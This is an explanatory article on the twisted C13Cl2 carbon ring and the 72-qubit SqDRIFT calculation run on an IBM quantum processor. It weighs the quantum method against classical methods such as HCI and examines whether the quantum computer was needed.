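The team compares C13Cl2 with cyclobutadiene, whose singlet stretches from a square into a rectangle. Monino and colleagues calculate four equal bonds of 1.449 ångströms in the square, and alternating bonds of 1.354 and 1.566 ångströms in the rectangle. The square is the transition state between two equivalent rectangles, which have their long and short bonds exchanged. The flat singlet of C13Cl2 is likewise the transition state between M and P.

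Cyclobutadiene's triplet stays square, just as the triplet of C13Cl2 stays nearly flat. In both molecules, the singlet is more stable than the triplet even before the singlet distorts. This is surprising because electrons in orbitals of equal energy usually have parallel spins, which is why simple Hückel theory wrongly gives square cyclobutadiene a triplet ground state.

The symmetry of square cyclobutadiene forces two of its orbitals to have the same energy, but no symmetry relates the in-plane orbitals of the flat C13Cl2 ring to its out-of-plane ones, so their energies need not be equal. They are similar because a carbon with two neighbours has two nearly equivalent p orbitals.

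Distortion lowers the energy of cyclobutadiene by 8.93 kilocalories per mole (0.39 eV), according to the best estimate by Monino and colleagues. The figure for C13Cl2, 0.26 eV, is smaller but comparable. Such energies are hard to calculate accurately, even for a ring of four carbons. With one family of methods, their results for cyclobutadiene differed by as much as 10 kilocalories per mole (0.43 eV), depending on the approximation they chose. The experimental range for cyclobutadiene is also wide, from 1.6 to 10 kilocalories per mole. The 0.26 eV for C13Cl2 could therefore plausibly be off by a tenth of an electronvolt or more.

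### Rings with 12 and 14 carbons

A flat ring of $N$ carbons with two chlorines has $N$ out-of-plane p orbitals and $N-2$ in-plane ones. If unpaired electrons cause the twist, rings with an even number of carbons should not twist. Rončević and colleagues used density functional theory (DFT) to test this on C12Cl2, which has two six-bond segments, and C14Cl2, which has two seven-bond segments. DFT is a method that needs less computation, works from the electron density and represents the electrons with a single determinant.

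| Molecule | π electrons if flat | Twist, DFT | Twist, CASPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C12Cl2 | 12 + 10 | 0° | – |
| C13Cl2 | 13 + 11 | 37.3° | 24.3° |
| C13H2 | 13 + 11 | – | 40.2° |
| C14Cl2 | 14 + 12 | 0° | – |

Both even-numbered rings came out flat, as the explanation predicts. The twist doesn't depend on chlorine, since C13H2 is also twisted. If anything, replacing hydrogen with chlorine reduces the twist. The triplet of C13H2, however, is nearly flat, with a twist of 5.6 degrees.

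C12Cl2 is a more useful test than C14Cl2 of whether the ring's shape depends more on its separate segments or on the electron count of the whole ring. A free chain with six bonds is most stable with its ends at right angles. C12Cl2 has two such segments, so if the segments determined the shape, it should twist at least as readily as C13Cl2. Its flat shape suggests that the electron count of the whole ring matters more. C14Cl2 can't distinguish between the two explanations because a seven-bond chain is most stable with its ends parallel, so both predict a flat ring.

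But DFT may be unreliable for C12Cl2. The molecule's ten in-plane p orbitals form two groups of five, separated by the two chlorine-bearing carbons. Each group has an odd number of electrons, so one electron in each is left unpaired, and these two can pair only through the weak interaction across those carbons. DFT's single determinant can describe such a pair badly. A CASPT2 calculation would be more convincing.

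DFT also gives C13Cl2 itself 13 degrees more twist than CASPT2 does, possibly because a single determinant puts both frontier electrons entirely in one helical orbital, which exaggerates the energy gained by twisting. The two methods also divide the twist differently between the chlorines. One would expect both ends of an isolated molecule to tilt equally, and with DFT they do, by 18.6 and 18.7 degrees, but with CASPT2 they tilt by 15.8 and 8.5 degrees. This asymmetry may not be real, because the team stopped adjusting the atoms at a fairly loose threshold. The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact angle.

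Electron counting also cannot be the whole explanation, because the two isomers of C13Cl2 that stayed flat in the experiments have the same 13 and 11 electrons. Twisting can stabilise an odd-numbered ring, but the gain must be large enough to outweigh the ring's stiffness and bring the singlet below the triplet. Rončević and colleagues attribute the final shape of C13Cl2 to competing strain from its two segments, one of which favours a twist and the other a flat ring.

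### Is the twisted ring aromatic?

The team also calculated how each state would respond to a magnetic field, using a version of the nucleus-independent chemical shift called NICS(2)zz. This is the shielding two ångströms above the ring when the field is perpendicular to it. *A heuristic approach to evaluate peri interactions versus intermolecular interactions* explains that the π electrons are easier to detect above the ring than at its centre, where the ordinary bonds have a large effect on the shielding. Negative values suggest an aromatic ring and positive values an antiaromatic one.

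For the isolated molecule, Rončević and colleagues found values of 6.2 parts per million (ppm) for the triplet, 3.3 ppm for the singlet in the triplet's flat shape and −3.7 ppm for the twisted singlet. By these values, the triplet is antiaromatic, the flat singlet is less so, and the twisted singlet is weakly aromatic. The researchers attribute the change to the configurations in which the two frontier electrons share an orbital.

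The last value changes sign if the calculation uses the atoms' positions on salt. The twisted singlet then comes out weakly antiaromatic, even though its twist is only 0.4 degrees larger.

A ring with two π systems can be this sensitive if they carry currents in opposite directions. Rončević, Leslie and colleagues (2023), in *Aromaticity Reversal Induced by Vibrations in Cyclo[16]carbon*, found an extreme case in the lowest triplet state of a 16-carbon ring. One π system carries a diatropic current, which hardly changes with the shape of the ring. The other carries a paratropic current, which grows quickly as the bonds become more equal in length, because the gap between two of its orbitals shrinks. Changes in shape that require only about 0.07 eV shifted the total current from 0.9 times that of benzene to 2.3 times that of benzene in the opposite direction. Rončević and colleagues suspect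 that C13Cl2 also has both kinds of current. If they nearly cancel, a small shift in the atoms can reverse the total current.

The twisted singlet's calculated NICS value is close to zero, which neither of the usual rules predicts. Twenty-four is a $4n$ number, so the singlet should be strongly antiaromatic by the Hückel rule and strongly aromatic by the Möbius rule. By Baird's rule, a ring's aromaticity should reverse between the singlet and the triplet, whether the ring is Hückel or Möbius. But when the team calculated a triplet in the twisted shape, its NICS values were very similar to the singlet's.

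Rončević and colleagues suggest that the half-Möbius topology may explain the near-zero value, and say that this kind of aromaticity needs more study. But a value near zero is weak evidence for a new topology, because two opposing currents could produce it in almost any kind of ring, and so could the weak links past carbons 1 and 7.

### More aromatic with less symmetry

According to Chemistry World's *First half-Möbius molecule made*, no molecule before C13Cl2 was known to gain aromaticity by losing symmetry. This gain matches the calculated change from 3.3 to −3.7 ppm when the flat singlet twists and loses its mirror plane.

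In benzene, losing symmetry has the opposite effect. If its bonds start to alternate in length, its ring current weakens and it becomes less aromatic. But square cyclobutadiene becomes less antiaromatic when its bonds alternate, so losing symmetry can move a ring in the aromatic direction. C13Cl2 is unusual because the calculated value crosses zero.

But it probably isn't the first case. In the 2023 calculations on cyclo[16]carbon, the triplet changes from antiaromatic to aromatic as its bonds go from equal to alternating, a change that also lowers its symmetry. The same paper mentions a hexaphyrin, a large ring related to porphyrins, that can change between an antiaromatic Hückel shape and an aromatic Möbius one.

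The description also fits only the isolated molecule. On salt, where the team made C13Cl2, their own calculations give a weakly antiaromatic twisted form. Wang and colleagues find the opposite trend even without the salt, with a strongly aromatic flat ring and a weakly antiaromatic twisted one. Their flat ring may be closer to the arrangement with 14 and 10 electrons, both aromatic numbers by the Hückel rule.

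## The calculation on IBM's quantum processor

The conventional calculations treated only 12 of the molecule's electrons explicitly. To check whether that was enough, Rončević and colleagues ran a larger calculation, with 32 electrons in 36 orbitals, partly on one of IBM's quantum processors. The 32 electrons are the 24 carbon π electrons and four from each chlorine atom, which mix with the π system.

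### Counting the determinants

With 12 electrons in 12 orbitals, there are 924 ways to place the six spin-up electrons and 924 ways to place the six spin-down ones, which gives the 853,776 determinants of the conventional calculations. With 32 electrons in 36 orbitals, there are 16 of each spin, and the count becomes

$$\binom{36}{16}^2 = 7{,}307{,}872{,}110^2 \approx 5.3\times10^{19}$$

The negative ion (anion) has one more electron and about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ determinants. Storing one 8-byte number for each of the neutral molecule's determinants would take about 430 million terabytes.

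A calculation of this size can therefore include only a tiny fraction of the determinants. The largest selection in this work had 20 million, or about one in 2.7 trillion. The quantum processor only proposed which determinants to include, and a conventional computer did the rest of the calculation.

### One qubit for each spin orbital

The team assigned a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, to each of the 72 spin orbitals. Measuring all the qubits gives a string of ones for occupied orbitals and zeros for empty ones, which represents one determinant. Before measurement, the qubits can be in a superposition of many such strings, just as a wave function is a weighted sum of many determinants.

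This encoding is called the Jordan–Wigner mapping. A wave function changes sign when two electrons swap places, and the processor has to keep track of those signs. Moving an electron from one spin orbital to another therefore involves all the qubits in between, which makes the circuit longer. Piccinelli, Baiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced the SqDRIFT algorithm in *Quantum chemistry with provable convergence via randomized sample-based Krylov quantum diagonalization*. They shortened the circuits by reordering the qubits separately for each one, so that the orbitals each circuit uses are close together.

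For C13Cl2, the team took the orbitals for the quantum calculation from a smaller, conventional CASSCF calculation with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals, whose results the quantum calculation was meant to check. The neutral molecule's starting determinant has two electrons in each of the 16 lowest orbitals and none in the other 20.

### Why not just measure the ground state?

Preparing the molecule's ground state on a quantum computer and measuring it repeatedly would be a poor way to find determinants, even if it were possible. In naphthalene, which Piccinelli and colleagues used as a test case, a single determinant has 81 percent of the weight in the ground state, so about four out of five measurements would return that same determinant.

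Sampling is more efficient when all the important determinants come up about equally often. Seeing all of 1,000 equally likely determinants takes roughly 7,000 samples, but if the rarest one has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up in each sample, finding it takes about a million.

SqDRIFT gets closer to an even distribution by letting the starting determinant $|\psi_0\rangle$ change with time:

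$$|\psi(t)\rangle = e^{-iHt}|\psi_0\rangle$$

Here $H$ is the Hamiltonian, the operator for the molecule's energy. The starting determinant isn't an exact energy state, so during this evolution the state spreads to other determinants that the Hamiltonian connects to it. An exact energy state would change only in phase, and every measurement would return the same string. The algorithm samples the state at several different times and pools the results.

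The Hamiltonian of C13Cl2 in this active space is a sum of 222,814 operators,

$$H = \sum_i c_i h_i$$

where each $h_i$ acts on one or two electrons, typically by moving them between orbitals, and $c_i$ gives its strength. A circuit that applied all of these operators would be far too long for a current processor, because errors build up with every operation. Rončević and colleagues also considered a more compact circuit designed for today's machines, the local unitary cluster Jastrow ansatz. It would have needed 286 successive layers of two-qubit operations, which they judged to be too many.

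### Drawing terms at random

SqDRIFT instead uses many short circuits, each with only a few randomly chosen terms. The method of choosing them, qDRIFT, comes from a 2019 paper by Earl Campbell. A circuit with $N$ terms applies

$$V = \prod_{j=1}^{N} e^{-ih_{m_j}t\lambda/N}, \qquad \lambda = \sum_i |c_i|$$

where $m_j$ is the index of the $j$-th term drawn. Every term acts for the same length of time, $t\lambda/N$, whatever its strength. The strong terms have more influence because they come up more often. The team calls each drawn term an excitation.

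The published descriptions differ on how often a term should be sampled. In the supplement to the half-Möbius paper, Rončević and colleagues give a probability proportional to $|c_i|^2$. In their follow-up paper on C13Cl2, Piccinelli and colleagues give one proportional to $|c_i|$. The original SqDRIFT paper gives $c_i/\lambda$, with all the coefficients defined as positive, which is equivalent to the follow-up's rule. *Spin-adapted sample-based quantum diagonalization with randomized time evolution* (Barison, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the same probability as the original SqDRIFT paper.

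The version without the square is correct. A term with coefficient $c_i$ comes up $Nc_i/\lambda$ times on average and acts for $t\lambda/N$ each time, so its total is

$$\frac{Nc_i}{\lambda}\times\frac{t\lambda}{N} = c_i t$$

which is exactly its share of the full time evolution. With squared coefficients, a term ten times as strong as another would come up a hundred times as often, and the circuits would on average follow the wrong Hamiltonian.

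The square may just be a mistake in the write-up, since the supplement cites the SqDRIFT paper for its method and also leaves the factor $\lambda/N$ out of its formula for the circuit. If the team did use squares, the proof that the method converges wouldn't apply, but the energies would still be valid because the conventional computer calculates them in the same way wherever the determinants come from.

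### Does the convergence guarantee apply?

Piccinelli and colleagues proved that SqDRIFT finds all the important determinants with high probability under certain conditions. The ground state must be concentrated. This means that nearly all of its weight lies in a set of determinants whose number grows no faster than a power of the system's size, and that none of these determinants has too small a weight. The starting determinant must have a reasonable overlap with the ground state. The calculation must also use enough circuits and samples, and the circuits must be long enough to approximate the time evolution.

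C13Cl2 could well meet the first two conditions. A multireference state can still be concentrated if its weight isn't spread over too many determinants. In the conventional calculations, the two frontier orbitals of the twisted singlet hold 1.5 and 0.5 electrons. Counting only those two orbitals, the starting determinant would have about three quarters of the weight. Including the other electrons would lower that share, but the overlap would probably still be large enough.

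The length of the circuits is the problem. If $L$ determinants matter, the theorem limits the probability of missing at least one of them to

$$p_{\text{fail}} \le L\left[(1-\delta)(1-p)^S+\delta\right]^{N_r}, \qquad p = \left(\frac{|\gamma_0|\sqrt{\beta}}{d}-\varepsilon\right)^2$$

for $N_r$ random circuits with $S$ samples each. Here $|\gamma_0|^2$ is the overlap, $\beta$ is roughly the smallest weight among the important determinants, and $d$ is the number of time-evolved states. The error from using a short random circuit is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the chance that a given circuit has an even larger error. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $|\gamma_0|\sqrt{\beta}/d$, which is always less than 1.

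For a longest evolution time $T$ and $n$ qubits, the error is

$$\varepsilon = T\lambda\left(\frac{T\lambda}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{11\ln(2^{n+1}/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

The team used circuits with 5, 10 or 15 excitations. With 72 qubits and 15 excitations, the square root is greater than 6 for any value of $\delta$. Even for the shortest evolution time in the experiment, one atomic unit (24 attoseconds), $\varepsilon$ is less than 1 only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.16 hartrees, or 4.5 eV.

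The supplement doesn't give $\lambda$, but it must be larger than that. Removing two electrons from the molecule takes about 19 eV by the team's CASPT2 figures, and $\lambda$ must be at least half of any energy difference that the Hamiltonian's terms produce. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this run.

The run could still have succeeded, because the theorem describes the worst case. Piccinelli and colleagues note that bounds of this sort can overestimate the real error by orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that the circuits current processors can handle give only a "relatively crude approximation" of the time evolution. An inaccurate evolution changes how often each determinant comes up, but Barison and colleagues explain that this does no harm as long as all the important ones still have a reasonable chance of appearing.

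In noiseless simulations of naphthalene, short circuits with 10 excitations each were enough to beat CISD, a standard method that includes every determinant differing from the starting one by one or two electrons. With 25 excitations, the error fell below 0.0016 hartrees (0.04 eV), which chemists usually consider accurate. But the naphthalene calculation used only 10 electrons in 10 orbitals, and naphthalene's ground state is much closer to a single determinant than that of C13Cl2.

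In the naphthalene simulations, circuits with 5 excitations sampled a small set of determinants almost evenly, and in most of these only one or two electrons had moved. The set is small because each excitation can turn a determinant into at most one other, so it can at most double the number of determinants. Without noise, a circuit with 5 excitations can therefore produce no more than 32 different determinants, while one with 15 could in principle produce 32,768. The variety of determinants comes from running many different circuits.

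### The run on ibm_kingston

Rončević and colleagues used ibm_kingston, a 156-qubit superconducting processor from the second revision of IBM's Heron family. For each combination of excitation number (5, 10 or 15) and evolution time (1, 2 or 3 atomic units), they generated 500 random circuits for the neutral molecule and 500 for its anion, a total of 4,500 circuits each. They ran each circuit 1,024 times, which gave about 4.6 million samples for the neutral molecule and the same number for the anion.

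Many of those samples would have contained errors. The median error rate was 0.21 percent for a two-qubit operation and 0.85 percent for reading out a qubit. Even if the circuits ran perfectly, a 0.85 percent readout error on every qubit would leave only about 54 percent of samples with all 72 digits correct.

To filter out errors, the team discarded every sample with the wrong number of electrons. Excitations move electrons without creating or destroying any, so a wrong count reveals an error. A string with one digit flipped from 0 to 1 has an extra electron and fails this check, but if another digit also flips from 1 to 0, the count is correct and the faulty string passes. The next step can give the bad determinant a weight close to zero, so it doesn't spoil the result, but it takes up space that a better one could have used.

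### From samples to a wave function

The rest of the calculation ran on an ordinary computer cluster. The researchers used batches of 500 to 5,000 samples to build the set of determinants for the final calculation.

In the standard SqDRIFT procedure, the computer splits each string into a spin-up half and a spin-down half, then pairs every distinct spin-up half with every distinct spin-down half. About 4,500 halves of each kind are enough to make 20 million determinants. A batch of 5,000 samples contains at most 5,000 different determinants, so more than 99.9 percent of the largest set must have come from the pairing. The pairing also adds larger rearrangements. For example, combining a spin-up half and a spin-down half that each have two displaced electrons gives a determinant with four, even if no single sample had four.

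In the next step, diagonalization, the computer calculates how strongly the Hamiltonian couples each pair of determinants in the set and finds the combination with the lowest energy. The largest cases took about 10 minutes on up to 30 processor cores.

The resulting wave function may not have a definite total spin. A determinant with one spin-up and one spin-down electron in two different orbitals is an equal mixture of singlet and triplet. A pure singlet also needs the determinant with those two spins exchanged, and states with more unpaired electrons need larger groups of determinants. Barison and colleagues later showed that a sampled set generally lacks some of these determinants, even if every circuit preserves the total spin. They fixed this by adding the missing ones. The earlier half-Möbius paper by Rončević and colleagues doesn't report the total spin of its SqDRIFT states. This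 would be useful to know because C13Cl2 has a low-lying triplet.

### The energies

Adding determinants can lower the calculated energy, but never below the exact value for the chosen active space. A lower result is therefore always a better one. The best energies, in electronvolts, were:

| Method | Neutral molecule | Anion | Electron affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | −38,475.67 | −38,478.69 | 3.0 |
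| SqDRIFT | −38,481.24 | −38,482.29 | 1.05 |
| Extended SqDRIFT | −38,482.192 | −38,484.405 | 2.2 |
| CASPT2 | – | – | 2.1 |

The total energies are hard to judge on their own, because almost all of each number comes from electrons close to the nuclei. The electron affinity is more informative. It is the energy released when the molecule takes up an electron:

$$EA = E_{\text{neutral}} - E_{\text{anion}}$$

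The affinities for the first three methods in the table are differences between the published energies. Rončević and colleagues calculated the CASPT2 value separately.

Hartree–Fock overestimates the electron affinity, probably because a single determinant describes the neutral molecule worse than the anion. The neutral molecule has two electrons shared unevenly between two frontier orbitals, while the anion has three electrons in the same orbitals, so there are fewer ways to arrange them.

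SqDRIFT greatly improves both energies, lowering the neutral molecule's by 5.57 eV but the anion's by only 3.60 eV. The anion's energy therefore remains too high relative to the neutral molecule's, and the affinity drops to 1.05 eV, about half the CASPT2 value. The guarantee that lower is better applies to each energy separately, not to the difference between them. The team doesn't explain why the anion's energy improved less.

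The best SqDRIFT energies for both the neutral molecule and the anion came from the circuits with 5 excitations. The published results also include circuits with 10 excitations, but not 15. In theory, longer circuits should do better. Piccinelli and colleagues had seen the same reversal with coronene, a flat molecule of seven fused carbon hexagons, on another processor of the same generation. They attributed it to noise in the longer circuits. Longer circuits also introduce more complicated rearrangements. In a set of fixed size, these leave less room for the simple two-electron rearrangements that mattered most in coronene.

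### What the classical extension repaired

Extended SqDRIFT is meant to fill the gaps without using the quantum processor again. It starts with the SqDRIFT wave function and keeps the determinants whose coefficients exceed a threshold. It then adds every determinant that can be reached from one of these by moving one or two electrons. In the neutral molecule's active space, each determinant has 148,640 such neighbours. A conventional computer then solves the problem again for the enlarged set.

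The extension lowered the neutral molecule's energy by another 0.95 eV and the anion's by 2.12 eV, so it evidently found important determinants that the sampling had missed, especially for the anion. The 1.16 eV difference between the two reductions raised the affinity from 1.05 to 2.2 eV, close to the CASPT2 value. In their follow-up, Piccinelli and colleagues attribute the need for this step to the limits of current hardware and point out that the extension still builds on determinants that the quantum processor found.

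The agreement with CASPT2 is encouraging, but it isn't a very strict test. The team used a threshold of 0.001 for the neutral molecule and 0.0005 for the anion, without explaining the difference. The lower threshold keeps more determinants to build on, which favours the anion, so equal thresholds might have given a lower affinity. CASPT2 also estimates the contribution of electrons outside its active space, which SqDRIFT leaves out, so a match to within 0.1 eV may be partly luck. The microscope measurements can't directly check the calculated affinity, because the 1.0 volt at which the molecule takes up an electron is measured relative to the electrons in the gold, while the affinity is relative to a free electron.

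A simpler benchmark is also available from the CASSCF calculation with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals. An exact calculation with 32 electrons in 36 orbitals should give a lower energy, because it allows all the same arrangements and many more. In the follow-up, Piccinelli and colleagues report that a repeat of the 72-qubit calculation, with better hardware and a more effective way of handling noisy samples, gave an energy below the CASSCF value. They don't claim this for the original run.

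### The Dyson orbital

The main purpose of the calculation was to predict the Dyson orbital for an added electron, the one that the team had imaged. To obtain it, Rončević and colleagues compared the neutral and anionic wave functions determinant by determinant:

$$d_\mu = \sum_{i,j}\left(c_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)^* c_j^{\text{anion}}\,\langle a_\mu^\dagger\sigma_i^{\text{neutral}}|\sigma_j^{\text{anion}}\rangle$$

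Each term measures how closely a determinant $\sigma_j$ of the anion matches a determinant $\sigma_i$ of the neutral molecule after an electron is added to orbital $\mu$. The coefficients $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the determinants' weights from the diagonalization. The neutral molecule and the anion have different sets of orbitals, so two determinants can match partially, and the computer has to calculate each match. With shared orbitals, they would either match fully or not at all. To save time, the team ignored coefficients smaller than 0.001, which they found had a negligible effect on the orbital.

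The result agreed well with the Dyson orbital from the conventional CASSCF calculation with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals. Rončević and colleagues concluded that 12 electrons are "sufficient to describe the system well". The quantum calculation, the largest in the paper, therefore mainly confirmed that the smaller one was adequate.

The researchers calculated this Dyson orbital from the SqDRIFT wave functions of the 5-excitation circuits, without the classical extension. These wave functions give an electron affinity about 1 eV too low, but that error matters less for the orbital's shape, which depends mostly on the few determinants with large coefficients. SqDRIFT can get those right while missing many of the determinants with tiny coefficients. Thousands of these small contributions can add up to a large amount of energy.

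But for the same reason, the match only moderately supports the smaller calculation. The determinants with large coefficients are the ones a 12-electron calculation is most likely to include already. The two calculations also share their starting orbitals, so they aren't fully independent. The published comparison consists of side-by-side pictures of the two orbitals, without a numerical overlap, which would be 1 for identical orbitals and 0 for unrelated ones and would have shown how closely they agree.

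IBM Research says on its blog that the quantum simulations helped reveal the helical pseudo-Jahn–Teller effect, the reason the ring twists, but the published quantum results cover only the twisted singlet and its anion. Showing that twisting lowers the energy also requires the energy of the flat singlet, which the team obtained from conventional calculations.

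## Whether the quantum computer was needed

According to IBM, understanding the molecule "required" a quantum simulation, which gave scientific insight that "would otherwise have remained out of reach". This could mean that the problem was too large for an exact calculation on an ordinary computer, that the quantum computer did better than the approximate methods chemists use for large problems, or that the team couldn't have made its discovery without it. The first is true, with some qualifications. But approximate methods on ordinary computers still give better energies for this molecule, and the team announced its discovery months before it published any quantum results.

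### 18 electrons and 32 electrons

In the press release, Rončević said that chemists can "exactly model" up to 18 electrons on classical computers, and that with IBM's quantum computer the team could "explore" 32. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the quantum run included only 20 million of the 5.3 × 10¹⁹ determinants that an exact calculation would need.

The exact calculations were larger than the quantum run, measured by the number of determinants. Eighteen electrons in 18 orbitals have about 2.4 billion determinants, more than 100 times as many as the largest set in the quantum run. *Critical Limitations in Quantum-Selected Configuration Interaction Methods* (Reinholdt, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) describes an even larger exact calculation, in which Gao and colleagues treated propane with a trillion determinants on 256 computing nodes.

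In their follow-up on C13Cl2, Piccinelli and colleagues cite that calculation and the quadrillion-determinant one by Shayit and colleagues to support a practical limit of about 10¹¹ determinants, but both calculations went well beyond that limit.

Classical computers still can't solve the C13Cl2 problem exactly, but neither did the quantum computer. In the supplement to the half-Möbius paper, Rončević and colleagues call an active space of this size "beyond the reach of conventional approaches", which is true only of exact ones. For the follow-up, the IBM researchers ran an approximate conventional method on even larger active spaces.

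### Aaronson's question and Chow's reply

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved in the study, raised this problem with Gizmodo when the paper came out. He accepted that the team had gone beyond exact classical simulation, but said the relevant question was "did they get any benefit compared to approximate classical simulation?" He also thought the paper treated the quantum hardware more or less as an afterthought. On the positive side, he said, this suggested that quantum computers were becoming so routine in chemistry that they were "barely even worth remarking on".

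Jerry Chow, then director of IBM Quantum, welcomed that last remark. "That's great—that's the whole point," he told Gizmodo, adding that it showed the technology was mature enough for specialists in other fields to use as a tool.

Chow has a point, since a few years ago a 72-qubit chemistry calculation would have been the subject of a paper rather than a section of its supplement. But a quantum computer can be easy to use without being better than the alternatives, and Chow's reply, at least as Gizmodo reported it, doesn't mention approximate methods. The IBM researchers who did the quantum computations tested those methods in the follow-up, which they posted the same month.

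### From 72 to 100 qubits

Piccinelli and colleagues, including Rončević and Gross, repeated the calculation for the neutral molecule with 36 orbitals and then extended it to 40 and 50. These calculations used 72, 80 and 100 qubits, two per orbital. They ran the 100-qubit circuits on ibm_pittsburgh, which has a newer revision of the Heron processor than the one used in the original study. For every size, they limited the final conventional calculation to about 10 million determinants.

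They also changed how they dealt with errors. In the original run, the team discarded every sample with the wrong number of electrons. In the follow-up, they repaired these samples using a procedure called configuration recovery, which Bonilla Vargas (2026) describes in *Machine learning for sample-based quantum diagonalization*, a review of the field. The computer first calculates how full each orbital is, on average, in the best wave function so far. It then flips digits in the faulty strings, preferring flips that bring them closer to those averages. The repaired strings give a better wave function, which gives better averages, and the cycle repeats. Piccinelli and colleagues also carried the most important determinants over from one round to the next.

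To compare the results, they again relied on the rule that a lower energy is better. It holds because any approximate wave function is a mixture of the molecule's exact energy states, and its energy is their weighted average:

$$E = \sum_k |a_k|^2 E_k \ge E_0, \qquad \sum_k |a_k|^2 = 1$$

Here $E_0$ is the energy of the exact ground state and $|a_k|^2$ is the share of state $k$ in the mixture. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so a bad wave function can make the energy too high but never too low. This rule applies to all the methods in the follow-up, which makes it possible to rank them without knowing the right answer. (It doesn't apply to CASPT2, whose perturbative correction can overshoot.)

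By this measure, the new 72-qubit result was better than both the original one and the conventional calculation with 12 electrons in 12 orbitals. The 80- and 100-qubit energies were also lower than the original 72-qubit energy. But heat-bath configuration interaction (HCI), a method that runs entirely on ordinary computers, gave lower energies than the quantum method with the same number of determinants. Piccinelli and colleagues state this explicitly, but they only plot the energies and don't give a number for the gap.

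For this molecule, the answer to Aaronson's question is no, at least on energy. The quantum method could still be faster, but the follow-up doesn't report running times for either method.

The improvement with size is also weak evidence that the quantum computer was needed, because HCI's energies fell in the same way as the number of orbitals increased. The drop shows that the added orbitals matter to the molecule, which is useful to chemists, but HCI alone could have shown this.

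### How HCI picks its determinants

HCI usually starts with the single Hartree–Fock determinant and builds outwards. In each round, the computer finds the best weights for the determinants it already has. It then looks at the ones it could reach from them and adds a new determinant $I$ if, for at least one existing determinant $J$,

$$|H_{IJ}\,c_J| > \varepsilon$$

where $H_{IJ}$ is the strength of the coupling between the two, $c_J$ is the weight coefficient of the existing determinant and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. A candidate gets in if it couples strongly to something that already matters. The rounds continue until hardly any new determinants pass the test. Lowering $\varepsilon$ lets in more of them and brings the energy closer to the exact value.

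HCI is much like the classical extension that the quantum method needs for its best energies. The main difference is that extended SqDRIFT adds every neighbour of the determinants it keeps, while HCI adds only the strongly coupled ones. Reinholdt and colleagues object that one could apply such extensions equally well to a classical selection, so the extensions don't show any benefit from the quantum samples.

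The quantum processor supplied the determinants that the extension builds on. A fair test of whether it was needed would run the same extension from an equally large set of determinants chosen by a classical method, but neither paper on C13Cl2 includes such a test.

### The case for future gains

Piccinelli and colleagues don't claim to have beaten classical methods. The title of their follow-up refers to "pathways towards quantum advantage", and they argue that SqDRIFT can still improve. They expect better energies from circuits with more excitations and from hardware with fewer errors, citing the improved 72-qubit result as an example. They also consider the two approaches different in kind, since HCI relies on a rule of thumb while SqDRIFT uses the molecule's own Hamiltonian to generate samples, and they cite the proof that SqDRIFT converges.

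The proof is the weakest part of this case. It shows that long enough circuits will eventually produce the important determinants, but not that they will do so sooner than HCI. HCI also approaches the exact answer as its threshold falls.

The improved 72-qubit result is better evidence, but the researchers changed the hardware and the treatment of errors together, so the published comparison can't show how much each contributed. The configuration recovery step runs on an ordinary computer. The researchers also postpone the question of how much the energies depend on the selected subspace.

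A more recent improvement, Barison and colleagues' spin-corrected version of SqDRIFT, might help more. In a test on a manganese complex, using an IBM Heron processor, it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer determinants than earlier ways of building the set, for comparable accuracy and the same circuit depth. If C13Cl2 behaves similarly, most of the 20 million determinants in the original run were probably unnecessary. But the test compared the method only with other ways of using quantum samples, so the saving doesn't by itself mean that it would outperform HCI.

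### Objections to quantum sampling in general

Reinholdt and colleagues had argued in early 2025 that methods of this kind would work poorly even on a perfect quantum computer. They drew samples from exact wave functions on an ordinary computer, so neither noise nor a poorly prepared state could affect the results. Their first test was on the nitrogen molecule, with 10 electrons in 22 orbitals and about 693 million determinants.

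A million samples gave about 15,000 different determinants, but a hundred million gave only about 182,000, because the common ones kept coming up again. For the same number of determinants, the quality was almost the same as HCI's. But getting within about a thousandth of a hartree of the exact energy took between 10⁸ and 10⁹ samples, whereas HCI needs no samples.

Reinholdt and colleagues argue that sampling more evenly avoids the repetition but fills the set with less important determinants, so the set must be larger to reach the same accuracy. They consider this trade-off unavoidable when sampling from a ground state.

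SqDRIFT partly avoids the repetition problem because it samples time-evolved states instead of the ground state. Reinholdt and colleagues mention time evolution as a possible way around the difficulty of preparing a good state. They also accept that some states might allow more efficient sampling, though they consider this mostly hypothetical. Their results therefore don't settle whether the quantum computer was needed for C13Cl2. The follow-up's comparison with HCI is more direct evidence, and it also favors the classical method, since HCI used its 10 million determinants more effectively.

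Another concern is that the quantum samples might not matter much. In *Improved quantum sampling methods for molecular simulations*, van Rossum and Cohn (2026) show that uniformly random samples can reproduce published benchmarks if the size of the final calculation is not limited. Noise makes the samples more varied, which enlarges the final calculation and lowers the energy. They conclude that a fair test has to control that size, as the follow-up on C13Cl2 does.

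Bonilla Vargas also describes work by Vaquero-Sabater and colleagues, who put random determinants through configuration recovery and got the same accuracy as with quantum samples. This suggests that the accuracy came mostly from the conventional part of the procedure. Reinholdt and colleagues report that in an earlier IBM experiment on an iron–sulfur cluster, only 0.44 percent of the samples had the right numbers of electrons before configuration recovery. Running random strings through the same steps would be an easy control for C13Cl2, but neither paper reports one.

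### A calculation with the same number of orbitals

The strongest illustration of what classical methods can do at this size comes from an iron–sulfur cluster with 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, which is more electrons than in the original C13Cl2 run and the same number of orbitals. Researchers studied the cluster with an IBM processor and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in the largest experiment of a 2025 paper.

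Belagali, Van Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient classical simulation of large-scale unitary cluster Jastrow circuits*, found a fast way to calculate the energy of the type of circuit in that experiment. On a laptop, it took less than a minute. They could then adjust the circuit's settings and reach a lower energy than the experiment had:

| Method | Where it ran | Energy (hartrees) |
|---|---|---|
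| Hartree–Fock | Ordinary computer | −326.547 |
| Quantum sampling | IBM processor and up to 6,400 nodes of Fugaku | −326.645 |
| Optimised circuit, simulated | One GPU node, three hours | −326.796 |
| DMRG | Ordinary computer | −327.239 |

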